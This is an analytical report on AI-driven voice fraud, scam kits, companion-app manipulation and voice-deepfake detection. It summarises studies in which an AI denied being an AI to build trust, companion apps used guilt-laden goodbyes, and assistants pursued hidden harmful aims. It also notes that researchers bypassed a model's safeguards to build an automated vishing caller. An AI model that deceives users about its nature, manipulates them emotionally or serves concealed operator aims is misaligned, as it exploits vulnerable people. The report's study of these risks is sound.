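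A scam may even be less convincing spoken than written if the synthetic voice is poor. Heiding and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, several of whom said that the sound of the AI calls had made them suspicious and that the same conversation seemed less artificial in writing. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is, but it fits the earlier finding that people who heard a moderately intrusive permission request were less willing to accept it than people who read it.

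### The cloned sister

The sister scenario doesn't isolate the effect of an emotional voice, because it differs from the Mastercard call in at least three ways: the voice is a clone, the caller is a relative and she is in distress. Any of these could have raised compliance on its own.

To separate the effects of voice (cloned or ordinary), caller (relative or stranger) and delivery (distressed or calm), researchers would need to test all eight combinations, keeping the words the same wherever possible. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, perhaps because research on why people fall for scams and research on fake audio have developed largely separately, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) observes.

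In the study by Heiding and colleagues, 32.6 per cent of people would or might comply when a human voice asked for a donation, although the caller was a stranger and the voice was not a clone. The share for the sister was 36.1 per cent, and the gap of 3.5 percentage points could easily be chance. The study spread 4,100 people over 37 versions, so each group would have had about 111 members if the groups were equal in size. In a group that small, a share of 36.1 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

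The participants also presumably had to imagine that the voice belonged to their own sister, since everyone assigned to the scenario evaluated the same call. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to the real situation. Researchers cloned the voice of one person in each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, then called the other person from a number they trusted. The participants found the calls highly persuasive and thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency. However, the study had only 14 participants and combined the familiar voice with a close relationship and a trusted number.

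### Recordings and real calls

The figure of 16.5 per cent could be too low because it comes from a survey about a recording, not from live calls. Survey participants know they are in a study, have time to think, and have no one trying to change their minds after they object. In a live call, the caller can respond to a person's particular worry and keep them from hanging up.

It could also be far too high. Survey respondents only have to say yes, whereas a real victim has to find her bank card or open her banking app, and may have second thoughts while doing so. Many people never answer calls from unknown numbers, or hang up after the first sentence. If one person in ten listened to the whole call, a compliance rate of 16.5 per cent among those listeners would be only 1.65 per cent of the numbers dialled. The survey is more useful for comparing scams than for predicting how many people would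 lose money.

### How often people recognised an AI caller

Listeners identified the AI voices as AI 70.3 per cent of the time. Sesame was the hardest to recognise, at 66.3 per cent. But listeners also mistook human callers for AI in 54.2 to 75.7 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario.

A fair measure of skill averages the two success rates:

(70.3 + 24.3) ÷ 2 = 47.3 per cent

(70.3 + 45.8) ÷ 2 = 58.1 per cent

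With transcripts, people recognised AI 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They seem to have been suspicious of everyone, as Heiding and colleagues also conclude, and to have had little ability to tell AI from humans.

Experience with AI did not help. People who never used it recognised AI callers 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent for those who used it often. Frequent users of voice assistants did no better than people who never used them. (These rates are lower than the overall 70.3 per cent, presumably because the researchers counted them on a different basis.)

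General suspicion offers some protection against fraudsters, whether the voice is human or synthetic, but it would also make people wary of a real bank calling about a real theft. Recognising a synthetic voice isn't enough to identify a fraudulent call, since companies now use such voices for customer service.

### Live calls to a pretend secretary

In an earlier experiment, people talked to an AI caller instead of listening to a recording. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built the caller, ViKing, from publicly available speech and language software. The language model's safeguards blocked their first attempt, but the researchers bypassed them.

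In one experiment, 240 people played the secretary of an invented company, using a sheet of fictitious information about it. Each person received three phone calls and didn't know that the callers were AI. Two of the calls were harmless, for example from a courier who needed the company's address. In the third, the caller tried to get confidential information by posing as the head of a partner firm who wanted the chief executive's direct number, as IT support asking for the secretary's password, or as a human resources employee asking for the secretary's Social Security number.

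The researchers gave four groups of 60 people increasingly explicit warnings. The two middle figures in the table are calculated from their count of failed calls.

| Instructions to the secretary | People who gave away confidential information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
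| Be careful, because phone fraudsters have already targeted the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Of the 240 people, 124 (52 per cent) disclosed the information. The warnings reduced disclosure considerably, but a third of the people given the strongest warning still disclosed the information. People revealed the chief executive's phone number most often (49 of 80), followed by the Social Security number (40 of 80) and the password (35 of 80).

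Of the 116 people who did not disclose the information, 48 never refused. They offered to transfer the call or asked the caller to send an email, and ViKing hung up. People who find it awkward to say no to a polite voice could respond the same way, though a more persistent caller might keep going.

Longer calls were less successful. Figueiredo and colleagues describe this effect as slight, because each additional second reduced the odds of success by only about 2 per cent. But it adds up quickly. Their coefficient of −0.0224 per second implies that an extra minute multiplies the odds by

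e^(−0.0224 × 60) = 0.26

so the odds fall by about three-quarters. Long calls may give people time to become suspicious. It is just as likely that the calls were long because people resisted, since ViKing ended the conversation once it had what it wanted. The result therefore doesn't show that a patient, comforting caller would fail by keeping someone on the line.

The disclosure rates are much higher than the survey's 16.5 per cent, but this doesn't mean live calls are three times as effective. The secretaries had no money or data of their own at stake, and their job in the experiment was to help callers. Everyone had also signed up for a study and was expecting calls. The researchers published the experiment again in 2025 as *Sounds Vishy* and repeated their warning that its results do not carry over directly to the real world.

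About 68 per cent of participants found the calls realistic, and 46 per cent considered the caller mostly or highly credible and trustworthy. ViKing was more successful with people who found it realistic. But the experiment did not compare a warm voice with a cold one. Each invented caller had a different personality and made a different request, so the effect of the caller's manner can't be separated from the effect of the request.

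### What an automated call earns

Heiding and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI phone fraud today is economic. They estimate that a fraudster paying human callers American wages would lose $27 an hour, while one using ElevenLabs, Gemini or Sesame would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. A fraudster using any of the other three systems would lose money.

These profits must also pay for building the system. The researchers estimate that this takes 260 hours, or five hours a week for a year, at $62 an hour, the average wage of a machine learning engineer:

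260 × $62 = $16,120

An ElevenLabs caller would need 226 days of nonstop calling to earn this back, which implies an hourly profit of

$16,120 ÷ (226 × 24) = $2.97

The same calculation gives $2.38 an hour for Gemini, which would take 282 days to pay for itself, and $1.03 an hour for Sesame, which would take 655 days. Listeners found Sesame's voice the hardest to recognise as AI, but it would take almost three times as long as ElevenLabs to break even.

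The payback period depends heavily on how many hours a day the software calls and how many lines it runs at once. Few people will discuss their bank account at night, and calling for only 12 hours a day would double the 226 days to 452. If the software ran 30 lines at once and each earned $2.97 an hour, it would recover the cost in 226 ÷ 30 ≈ 7.5 days of nonstop calling. That would require enough people to call, phone numbers that nobody had blocked yet and a way to move the stolen money, all of which may be harder to find than the software.

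The assumption about American wages is the weakest part of the comparison with human callers. Organised criminals run call centres, and they would be unlikely to do so if they lost $27 an hour on each caller. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to work in scam compounds. Those scams mostly begin with messages, but the same people could make phone calls.

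Phone fraud can be profitable without AI if human callers cost little enough. The ElevenLabs caller makes $2.97 an hour after its running costs, and a gang that spent $2 an hour on a human who took in as much money would also make a profit. AI makes phone fraud profitable for people who can't find cheap callers, and it lets existing gangs expand without recruiting or coercing more callers. Gangs that use it also have fewer employees who might talk to the police.

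ViKing's costs support the view that the calls themselves are cheap. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned people. Multiplying by the success rates gives the approximate cost of an attempt:

$0.50 × 46/60 = $0.38

$1.16 × 20/60 = $0.39

Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded with real victims, each success would cost about $39, which is very little compared with the savings a fraudster could steal.

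### Kits for rent

Criminals can rent such a system instead of building one. The security company Group-IB investigated Balonx Sistema, a fraud kit from Mexico that imitates more than 20 financial organisations, mainly through fake web pages. Customers pay 3,000 pesos a week (about $170) for an individual plan or 6,000 for an office plan with up to eight additional accounts. The kit's developer had left some of its code exposed online, so the investigators could see how it worked.

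They also found a separate module called CallFlow, which phones people and conducts the whole conversation without a human operator. It uses commercial AI services from OpenAI and ElevenLabs and speaks as "Carolina", an invented bank employee. By default it can handle 30 calls at once, and managers can secretly listen in.

CallFlow shows that criminals have turned automated calling into a product, but Group-IB's findings don't establish how well it works. Group-IB found campaigns for several banks and a database of phone numbers, which suggests that somebody was using the module or preparing to. The module's control panel displays a success rate, but Group-IB doesn't report it or say how many people Carolina has deceived. The kit as a whole has captured the details of more than 1,100 people since October 2025, but some or all of them may have been deceived by its web pages rather than by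 the calls.

Group-IB also estimates earnings of 1,728,000 pesos (about $99,000) from 12 steady users. This is exactly what 12 individual subscriptions would cost for 48 weeks:

12 × 3,000 × 48 = 1,728,000

The figure therefore seems to be the income of the person who rents out the kit, not the amount that its customers have stolen.

Group-IB says most victims can't distinguish Carolina from a human call-centre worker, but it doesn't mention any listening test. The claim is plausible, because listeners in the study by Heiding and colleagues were poor at telling humans and machines apart. The study's results also suggest that many people would be suspicious of Carolina even if they couldn't tell it was a machine.

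Carolina is not fully an emotionally supportive voice assistant, because CallFlow, like ViKing, works from a transcript of the victim's speech. Carolina could respond to the words "I'm frightened" but not to fear in the victim's voice.

A second kit gets victims to call the criminals. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, which criminals can buy for $4,000 plus 10 per cent of their profits. The victim receives an email that looks like a security alert from a company such as Google or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with a phone number to call. A human or an AI agent answers. Following a script, the AI describes suspicious activity on the victim's account, pretends to help recover it and asks for a six-digit verification code.

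This arrangement suits a reassuring voice particularly well because everyone who calls is already worried and looking for help. The criminal also wastes no time on people who ignore the email. The retired teacher might be less suspicious than if a stranger had called her, because she dialled the number herself. These are reasons to study such calls, but they don't show that a warm voice makes them more effective. Abnormal AI describes the script but says little about how the AI agent sounds.

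ATHR could also help criminals recover their upfront costs sooner. If an ATHR line earned $2.97 an hour, like the ElevenLabs caller, the buyer would keep about $2.67 after the seller's 10 per cent cut. At that rate, one line would recover the $4,000 in about 62 days, compared with 226 for a criminal who built the system from scratch. The real figure could be quite different, because the estimate by Heiding and colleagues isn't for a scheme in which victims make the call.

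A picture of ATHR's control panel showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions. Abnormal AI doesn't say how many of these involved the AI agent, or how many people gave up a code. Abnormal AI and Group-IB both sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. They are more reliable on what the kits contain than on how much harm the AI calls have done.

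### What the FBI's figures count

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of just over $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The centre had never counted AI separately. Huffman (2026) still cited the count on 1 December 2026 in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*.

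The table, based on figures from PPC Land, shows some of the main types of fraud.

| Type of fraud in complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise (impersonating an executive or supplier to redirect a payment) | $30.3 million |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $19.5 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19.0 million |
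| Personal data breach | $18.8 million |
| Employment fraud | Almost $13 million |
| Distress scams | More than $5 million |
| All complaints mentioning AI | $893.3 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of the losses. It often involves fake videos of celebrities and long exchanges of messages. The average complaint reported a loss of about $145,000. Distress scams, in which a fraudster imitates a relative in trouble, account for less than 1 per cent. They are the closest real equivalent to the survey's most effective caller, the cloned voice of a sister. A scam can persuade a large share of listeners and still cause modest total losses if criminals attempt it less often or ask for less money each time.

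In these figures, people aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the complaints that mentioned AI but reported 39 per cent of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. The higher losses don't necessarily mean that older people are easier to deceive, since they often have more savings to lose. The ViKing experiment found no significant link between a person's age and whether they gave away information, though it tested only whether they disclosed a piece of invented information.

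None of the categories shows how much of the fraud took place by voice. In business email compromise, AI might have written the email, cloned an executive's voice for a follow-up call, or both. A romance fraudster might have used a chatbot and never phoned. The complaints also don't record whether a voice sounded warm, frightened or flat, so the $893 million can't be used to estimate the harm from emotional voices.

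The figures also don't show that AI caused the losses. A victim who lost $50,000 to a fake investment adviser might have lost the same amount if a person had written the messages. To estimate what AI added, investigators would need to know how many people similar frauds would have reached and deceived without it.

The centre counts a complaint as involving AI only if the victim mentions it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling", because many victims never realise that they dealt with AI. This is probably right for investment fraud, where complaints mentioning AI accounted for only 7 per cent of the $8.6 billion lost. But some people who complained to the FBI about an AI voice may have been talking to a human, since listeners in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues thought that more than half of the human callers were AI.

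## How trust built over weeks can be exploited

An assistant that someone talks to every evening has weeks to win their trust, while a phone fraudster has a few minutes. Suppose a widower starts using such an assistant because the house is too quiet. At first it only comforts him. Later he mentions his wife's life insurance and the son who rarely calls, and the software stores both facts. A month later he runs most decisions past it. If it then recommends an investment, the suggestion seems to come from a friend who knows what he has been through.

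The proposed path to exploitation has four steps: the assistant comforts the user, the user confides in it, the user comes to rely on it, and the assistant makes a request. No study seems to have followed the same people through all four. Researchers have tested parts of the sequence, nearly always in typed chat. In the one trial that included voice, it was healthier for users than text in some ways.

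### Pauses that keep people talking

Counsellors often wait before they answer, which gives the other person time to say more. *Hear You in Silence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same. The researchers classified 289 moments from ten videos of counselling conversations by how the listener timed the reply. Listeners answered requests for information immediately. After a vague remark they waited two or three seconds and asked for more, and with someone in great distress they stayed silent for up to 16 seconds. The researchers then built a text chatbot that classified each message and waited accordingly, while a status line showed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly".

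Half of the fifty participants used this chatbot, and the other half used one that answered as quickly as it could. Each person read short stories that put them in the position of someone with career or relationship trouble, then typed to their chatbot about each problem for at least ten minutes.

People who used the pausing chatbot wrote more emotion words and more words like "I" and "my", which the researchers treat as signs of deeper disclosure. But they also took many more turns, and the word counts are totals, so sending more messages would raise the count of almost every kind of word. Message length doesn't have this problem, and it rose only from about 18 words to 20, which was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). The pauses seem to have kept people talking, but it is less clear that they made people more open. The participants were also discussing troubles from a story,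 so they weren't risking secrets of their own.

In the career conversations, pausing raised affective trust, the sense that the chatbot cares, from 4.73 to 5.45 out of 7. It made no significant difference to affective trust in the relationship conversations, where one might have expected a larger effect. Trust in the chatbot's competence did not change significantly in either type of conversation.

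One participant asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone, and found the slow answer more convincing than a quick one would have been. The delay came from a rule for that type of message, not from any extra thought about the question. Other participants took the pauses for a malfunction. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is more likely in speech, where three seconds of silence can sound like a lost connection, so a voice assistant would need shorter pauses and perhaps a murmured "well". They also warn that someone could use trust-building techniques like theirs to manipulate people.

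### What the software stores

What people disclose is more useful to a manipulator if the software stores it. A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless a developer supplies one. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) describe a simple way to supply that record, which they built for an experiment on romance scams. Every morning, their program assembled a new prompt from an invented life story, the goals for that day, a summary of each earlier day's chat and the last 20 messages. If someone mentioned a sick mother on Monday, the AI could ask after her on Thursday.

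The experiment didn't test a version without memory, so it doesn't show how much remembering contributed. Forgetting did little harm. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, but people readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today".

Human scammers use what people tell them about themselves mainly to choose their victims. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. One survivor had to find out each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. A supportive assistant could gather the same facts without asking, because people volunteer them. Earlier research on political persuasion found that tailoring arguments to the individual adds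 fairly little to their effect, but an operator could still use stored details to learn who has money and when it will arrive.

### Four weeks with text or a voice

The best evidence on reliance comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics or anything they liked.

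The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (for example, distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes harm). The table compares each voice with text at the end of the trial, using regression coefficients adjusted for people's starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. A negative number means the voice had a better result than text.

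| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences were statistically significant but small. They count against the assumption that a more human-sounding assistant must create more dependence. People who used the engaging voice, which is closest to an emotionally supportive assistant, were the least dependent of the three groups. Among people who were already fairly dependent early in the trial, those who used the engaging voice also ended up less dependent than those who used text.

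Adjusting for time spent may make voice look better than it is in practice. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Those who spent more time ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they saw other people less. Voice could therefore do less harm per minute but as much harm overall.

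Nobody assigned people to heavy use, so it may not have caused these problems. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more. But the advantages of voice faded as daily use increased, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text, so making an assistant sound businesslike is not an obvious safeguard. "Heavy" is relative, since participants averaged about five minutes a day and even the most active averaged less than half an hour, which the widower might exceed every night.

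The trial gives little support to the idea that disclosure leads to reliance. People who typed revealed more about themselves than people who spoke, perhaps because typing is more private, and they were also more dependent, which would fit the idea. But people assigned to personal topics became less dependent than those who could discuss anything, although they were slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Some people may come to rely on a chatbot because it helps them make decisions, without confiding in it.

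The trial can't isolate the effect of tone because the instructions for the two voices also changed their words. An AI classifier classed 43 per cent of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29 per cent for the neutral voice and 47 per cent for text. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could be due to the season or the holidays.

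In the trial, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so either could have led to the other. The chatbot never asked anyone for money or a favour, so the trial didn't test whether dependent users would have been more likely to agree.

### A request after seven days

The romance-scam experiment did include a request. In romance baiting, a scammer contacts many strangers, spends weeks or months becoming close to those who respond, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. In one operation that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages, mostly sending scripted messages. Senior staff took over to extract the money.

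AI is already part of this work. All 34 insiders the team interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described an AI that ran the whole friendship by itself. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI service. Their low cost is another reason to doubt estimates of scam profits that assume American wages.

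To find out whether an AI could build the friendship alone, the researchers told 22 people that they would chat with two strangers for a week in a study of online relationships. One stranger was a university employee and the other was an AI, which was instructed to deny being an AI if anyone asked. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though all the conversations stayed platonic. The AI's software added typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. The researchers allowed only text messages on WhatsApp, not calls or voice notes.

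After seven days, participants trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = .007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feeling of connection, and was not significant for reliability. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of people and the humans with 18 per cent.

In a group of 22, those rates correspond to about ten people and four people, a difference of about six. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, each with a different pretext, and some participants may simply have found the productivity app more useful. Another ten people dropped out before the end, and it is unknown how they would have responded.

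The AI may have earned its trust mostly by being available. Participants sent it 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular jobs, while the AI had no other duties. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", and another said its company was "almost addictive". Both remarks could refer to its kind words or to its constant replies. The comparison may also overstate the AI's advantage, because real scammers have more practice than the university staff and more to lose.

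The experiment doesn't show that the week of friendship was necessary. No participant received the request to install the app on the first day, so some might have agreed without the friendship. In the earlier experiment with live calls to a pretend secretary, about half the participants gave away confidential (though fictitious) information to an AI they had never spoken to before. A comparison group that received the request on the first day would show how much the week added.

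Participants had also believed that both partners were human. When the researchers revealed that one was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but participants may also have noticed oddities all week and explained them away. One had asked the AI whether it was using AI to reply, because its answers were so caring, and believed its claim that it was typing between work projects.

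### Goodbyes that are hard to finish

Companion apps make a much smaller request when they try to keep someone in the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving.

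In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies on average used emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, which suggests that an app can offer support without making it hard to leave.

The team then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person exchanged text messages with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

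| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that the user left a question unanswered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
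| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

According to the paper's summary, manipulative goodbyes increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure matches the increase in messages, and the ratio is so large because people who got a friendly farewell hardly wrote anything. Time spent increased about sixfold, by 82 seconds. That isn't much for one evening, but across millions of users it would give a company more time to show advertisements.

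Curiosity explained why the most effective reply worked. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves, and guilt didn't explain the effect of any tactic, even the needy one. Some stayed to object and others to be polite. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered courteously. One person offered to return after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just pretended to grab them.

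These results show that some manipulation works without a friendship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Fifteen minutes is still very short, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might matter more in a closer relationship. The widower might ignore a needy message on the first night but find the same message much harder to ignore after two months.

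A company can also learn which tactics it can use without driving users away. In a fourth experiment, people who read the needy or forceful replies were more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply caused no such backlash, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. That reply also held people longest, so a firm that tracked only cancellations would see no reason to remove it.

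All of this happened in text. A companion that sighs or sounds hurt when someone says goodbye might keep them talking longer than a written plea would, or it might put them off, as exaggerated voices did in the shopping experiment.

### When the assistant has a concealed aim

Unlike the AI in the romance experiment, an assistant can be open about being an AI and hide only its operator's aims. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it in writing with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the discussion, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the question about loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

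The researchers gave some assistants a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent, collecting data or encouraging spending. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, and the rest had none. Half the assistants in each group also received a profile of the user. In the paper's example, an assistant that aims to create dependence offers to be "the one place you come to" and mentions that the user is introverted.

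When the hidden aim was harmful, people were about twice as likely to shift towards the harmful belief, according to Shen and colleagues. Strictly speaking, it was the odds that doubled (an odds ratio of 2.01), which is a smaller effect than it sounds. If 40 per cent of people would otherwise have shifted that way, the odds would rise from 0.67 to 1.34, and the share would rise to

1.34 ÷ (1 + 1.34) = 57 per cent

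Beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, which is a large effect for one short conversation. But this average includes the assistants with no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure manipulation.

The researchers ran all the conversations through several existing programs that look for manipulative or unethical language, but the results had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the change in beliefs, and only weakly (0.14). An assistant can change someone's mind through ordinary, friendly advice that contains no recognisable trick.

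Shen and colleagues did not follow up with participants, so the changes may have faded quickly. They also didn't test whether weeks of support from the same assistant would have led to larger changes. The earlier eight-week test of covert political argument, which barely changed opinions, is a reason not to assume that it would.

### When attachment becomes exploitation

Talking to a supportive assistant helps many people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which AI companions reduced loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. In their overview of the field, *Conversational AI for Social Good (CAI4SG)*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that such systems can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. The systems are available at any hour, and people who fear being judged may tell them things they would not tell a therapist. Lee, Zhang and colleagues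 also warn of unhealthy dependence, particularly on companions that users treat as having feelings and needs.

Attachment isn't manipulation in itself. The widower may look forward to his evening conversation, and miss it when the internet is down, without anyone having taken advantage of him. Warmth, memory and patience don't distinguish the two cases, because a good assistant and a manipulative one can have all three. Shen and colleagues identify manipulation mainly by whether the influence is hidden, exploits a weakness and targets the individual. They ask separately whether the influence benefits the user or someone else.

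A practical test is to ask whose interest the influence serves and whether it would still work if the person knew about it.

If the assistant encourages the widower to phone his son, it does so for his benefit, and the encouragement would work just as well if the assistant explained that people tend to feel less lonely when they keep in touch with their families. The "one more thing" message serves the company, and it would probably stop working if the app added that it says this to everyone who tries to leave. After the romance experiment, one participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The AI in that experiment fails on both counts, because its instructions served a scammer's goals and the friendship depended on its claim to be human.

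Some influence still works after people learn its purpose. The arguments against conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* did, presumably because the facts were just as good. The pausing chatbot is a less clear case. A user would probably not mind learning that it pauses to give him time to think, but he might object to learning that it pauses to seem thoughtful.

The two questions can also have different answers. Some of the assistants in the experiment by Shen and colleagues concealed an aim meant to benefit the user. A health insurer might likewise have its assistant quietly steer customers towards more exercise. That would probably benefit them, but it would treat them as people to be managed, and some would resent it if they found out. How serious this is depends partly on how vulnerable the person is and whether the step can be undone. Steering someone into transferring savings is more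 serious than steering them into taking walks, because they can easily stop walking but may never recover the money.

A company that charges a monthly fee earns money when the widower keeps using the app, but staying may also be good for him. In that case, wanting him to stay is no more sinister than a café wanting its regulars to return, provided he would still pay if he knew how the app worked.

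A user should be asked whether he accepts an app built to make leaving difficult before he becomes attached to it. If he finds out after two months, he might stay anyway because he can't face the quiet house. That would show how strong his attachment is, but not that he would have agreed to the design at the start.

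## Detecting artificial voices and scam calls

Unlike the widower, who knows that his evening companion is software, someone who answers the phone may not know whether the caller is human or why they are calling. Listeners can try to recognise an artificial voice by ear. Software can analyse the sound for signs of synthesis, or analyse the conversation to identify what the caller is trying to get.

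Only software that follows the conversation looks for the fraud itself, since honest companies also use synthetic voices and human thieves have real ones.

### What listeners can hear

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people through an online game. Each round played one English clip, which was a real recording half the time and otherwise came from one of 138 systems that generate or convert speech. Players chose "real" or "fake" and immediately learned the answer. The table compares the results with those of a 2021 study that used the same game.

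| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips judged correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips judged correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people recognise fakes about as well as before but have become more suspicious of real speech. The last row, calculated from the first two, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Accuracy on fakes is a poor measure of skill by itself, because someone who calls every clip fake will get all the fakes right. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this:

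d′ = z(accuracy on fakes) + z(accuracy on real speech)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from 50 per cent on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An accuracy of 50 per cent gives 0 and 84 per cent gives about 1, so a person who guesses has a d′ of 0. The fall in accuracy on real speech alone lowers d′ by

z(0.727) − z(0.641) = 0.604 − 0.361 = 0.24

and the small fall on fakes brings the total drop to 0.29.

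Greater suspicion alone would not have changed players' sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell real clips from fakes, because suspicious people also catch more fakes. With the 2021 sensitivity, players who accepted 64.1 per cent of real clips would have caught about 80 per cent of fakes. They caught 71.2 per cent, so they had also become worse at telling the two apart.

Differences in the clips may explain much of this, because the 2026 fakes came from newer systems and some of the real recordings came from a collection that did not exist in 2021. The comparison therefore can't show how far the public's trust in real voices has fallen.

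Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, with players identifying 61.3 per cent of them. Practice helped a little, with overall accuracy rising from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after more than fifteen, though some of the weaker players may have given up by then. Phone users don't get this practice because nobody tells them after each call whether they guessed correctly.

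*Can You Tell It's AI?* tested clips closer to real fraud, but on only 22 listeners. They heard 16 scam-call openings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, about a bank, a tax debt, a lottery or a prize. Two human speakers and two AI voices read the same scripts, once calmly and once urgently. Listeners identified the speaker correctly 37.5 per cent of the time.

Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so this score does not necessarily mean they did worse than guessing. Someone who was unsure about a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would score 37.5 per cent on average. The researchers' estimate of d′ was close to zero, which also suggests guessing. The study had only 22 listeners and four voices, so it is weak evidence of how well people do in general.

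Listeners said they took pauses, an "um" or an expressive delivery as signs of a human, and distrusted voices that sounded too smooth or too flat. These clues could not have helped much, because the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of speaker. For five of the eight human clips, more listeners thought the speaker was AI than human. The much larger scam-call survey by Heiding and colleagues also found that people often mistake humans for machines. If people treat emotion as proof of a human speaker, an emotionally supportive assistant will pass for human more easily than a flat one, whether or not its maker intends this.

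Telling whether a voice belongs to a particular person is harder still. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80 per cent of the time.

### How software finds traces of synthesis

An artifact detector is a program that looks for small flaws speech synthesis leaves in the sound. Developers train it on thousands of clips labelled real or fake. On the clips in Müller and Choong's game, such a detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for the players. It did worse, at 83.7 per cent, on fakes from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text, a common design in free software.

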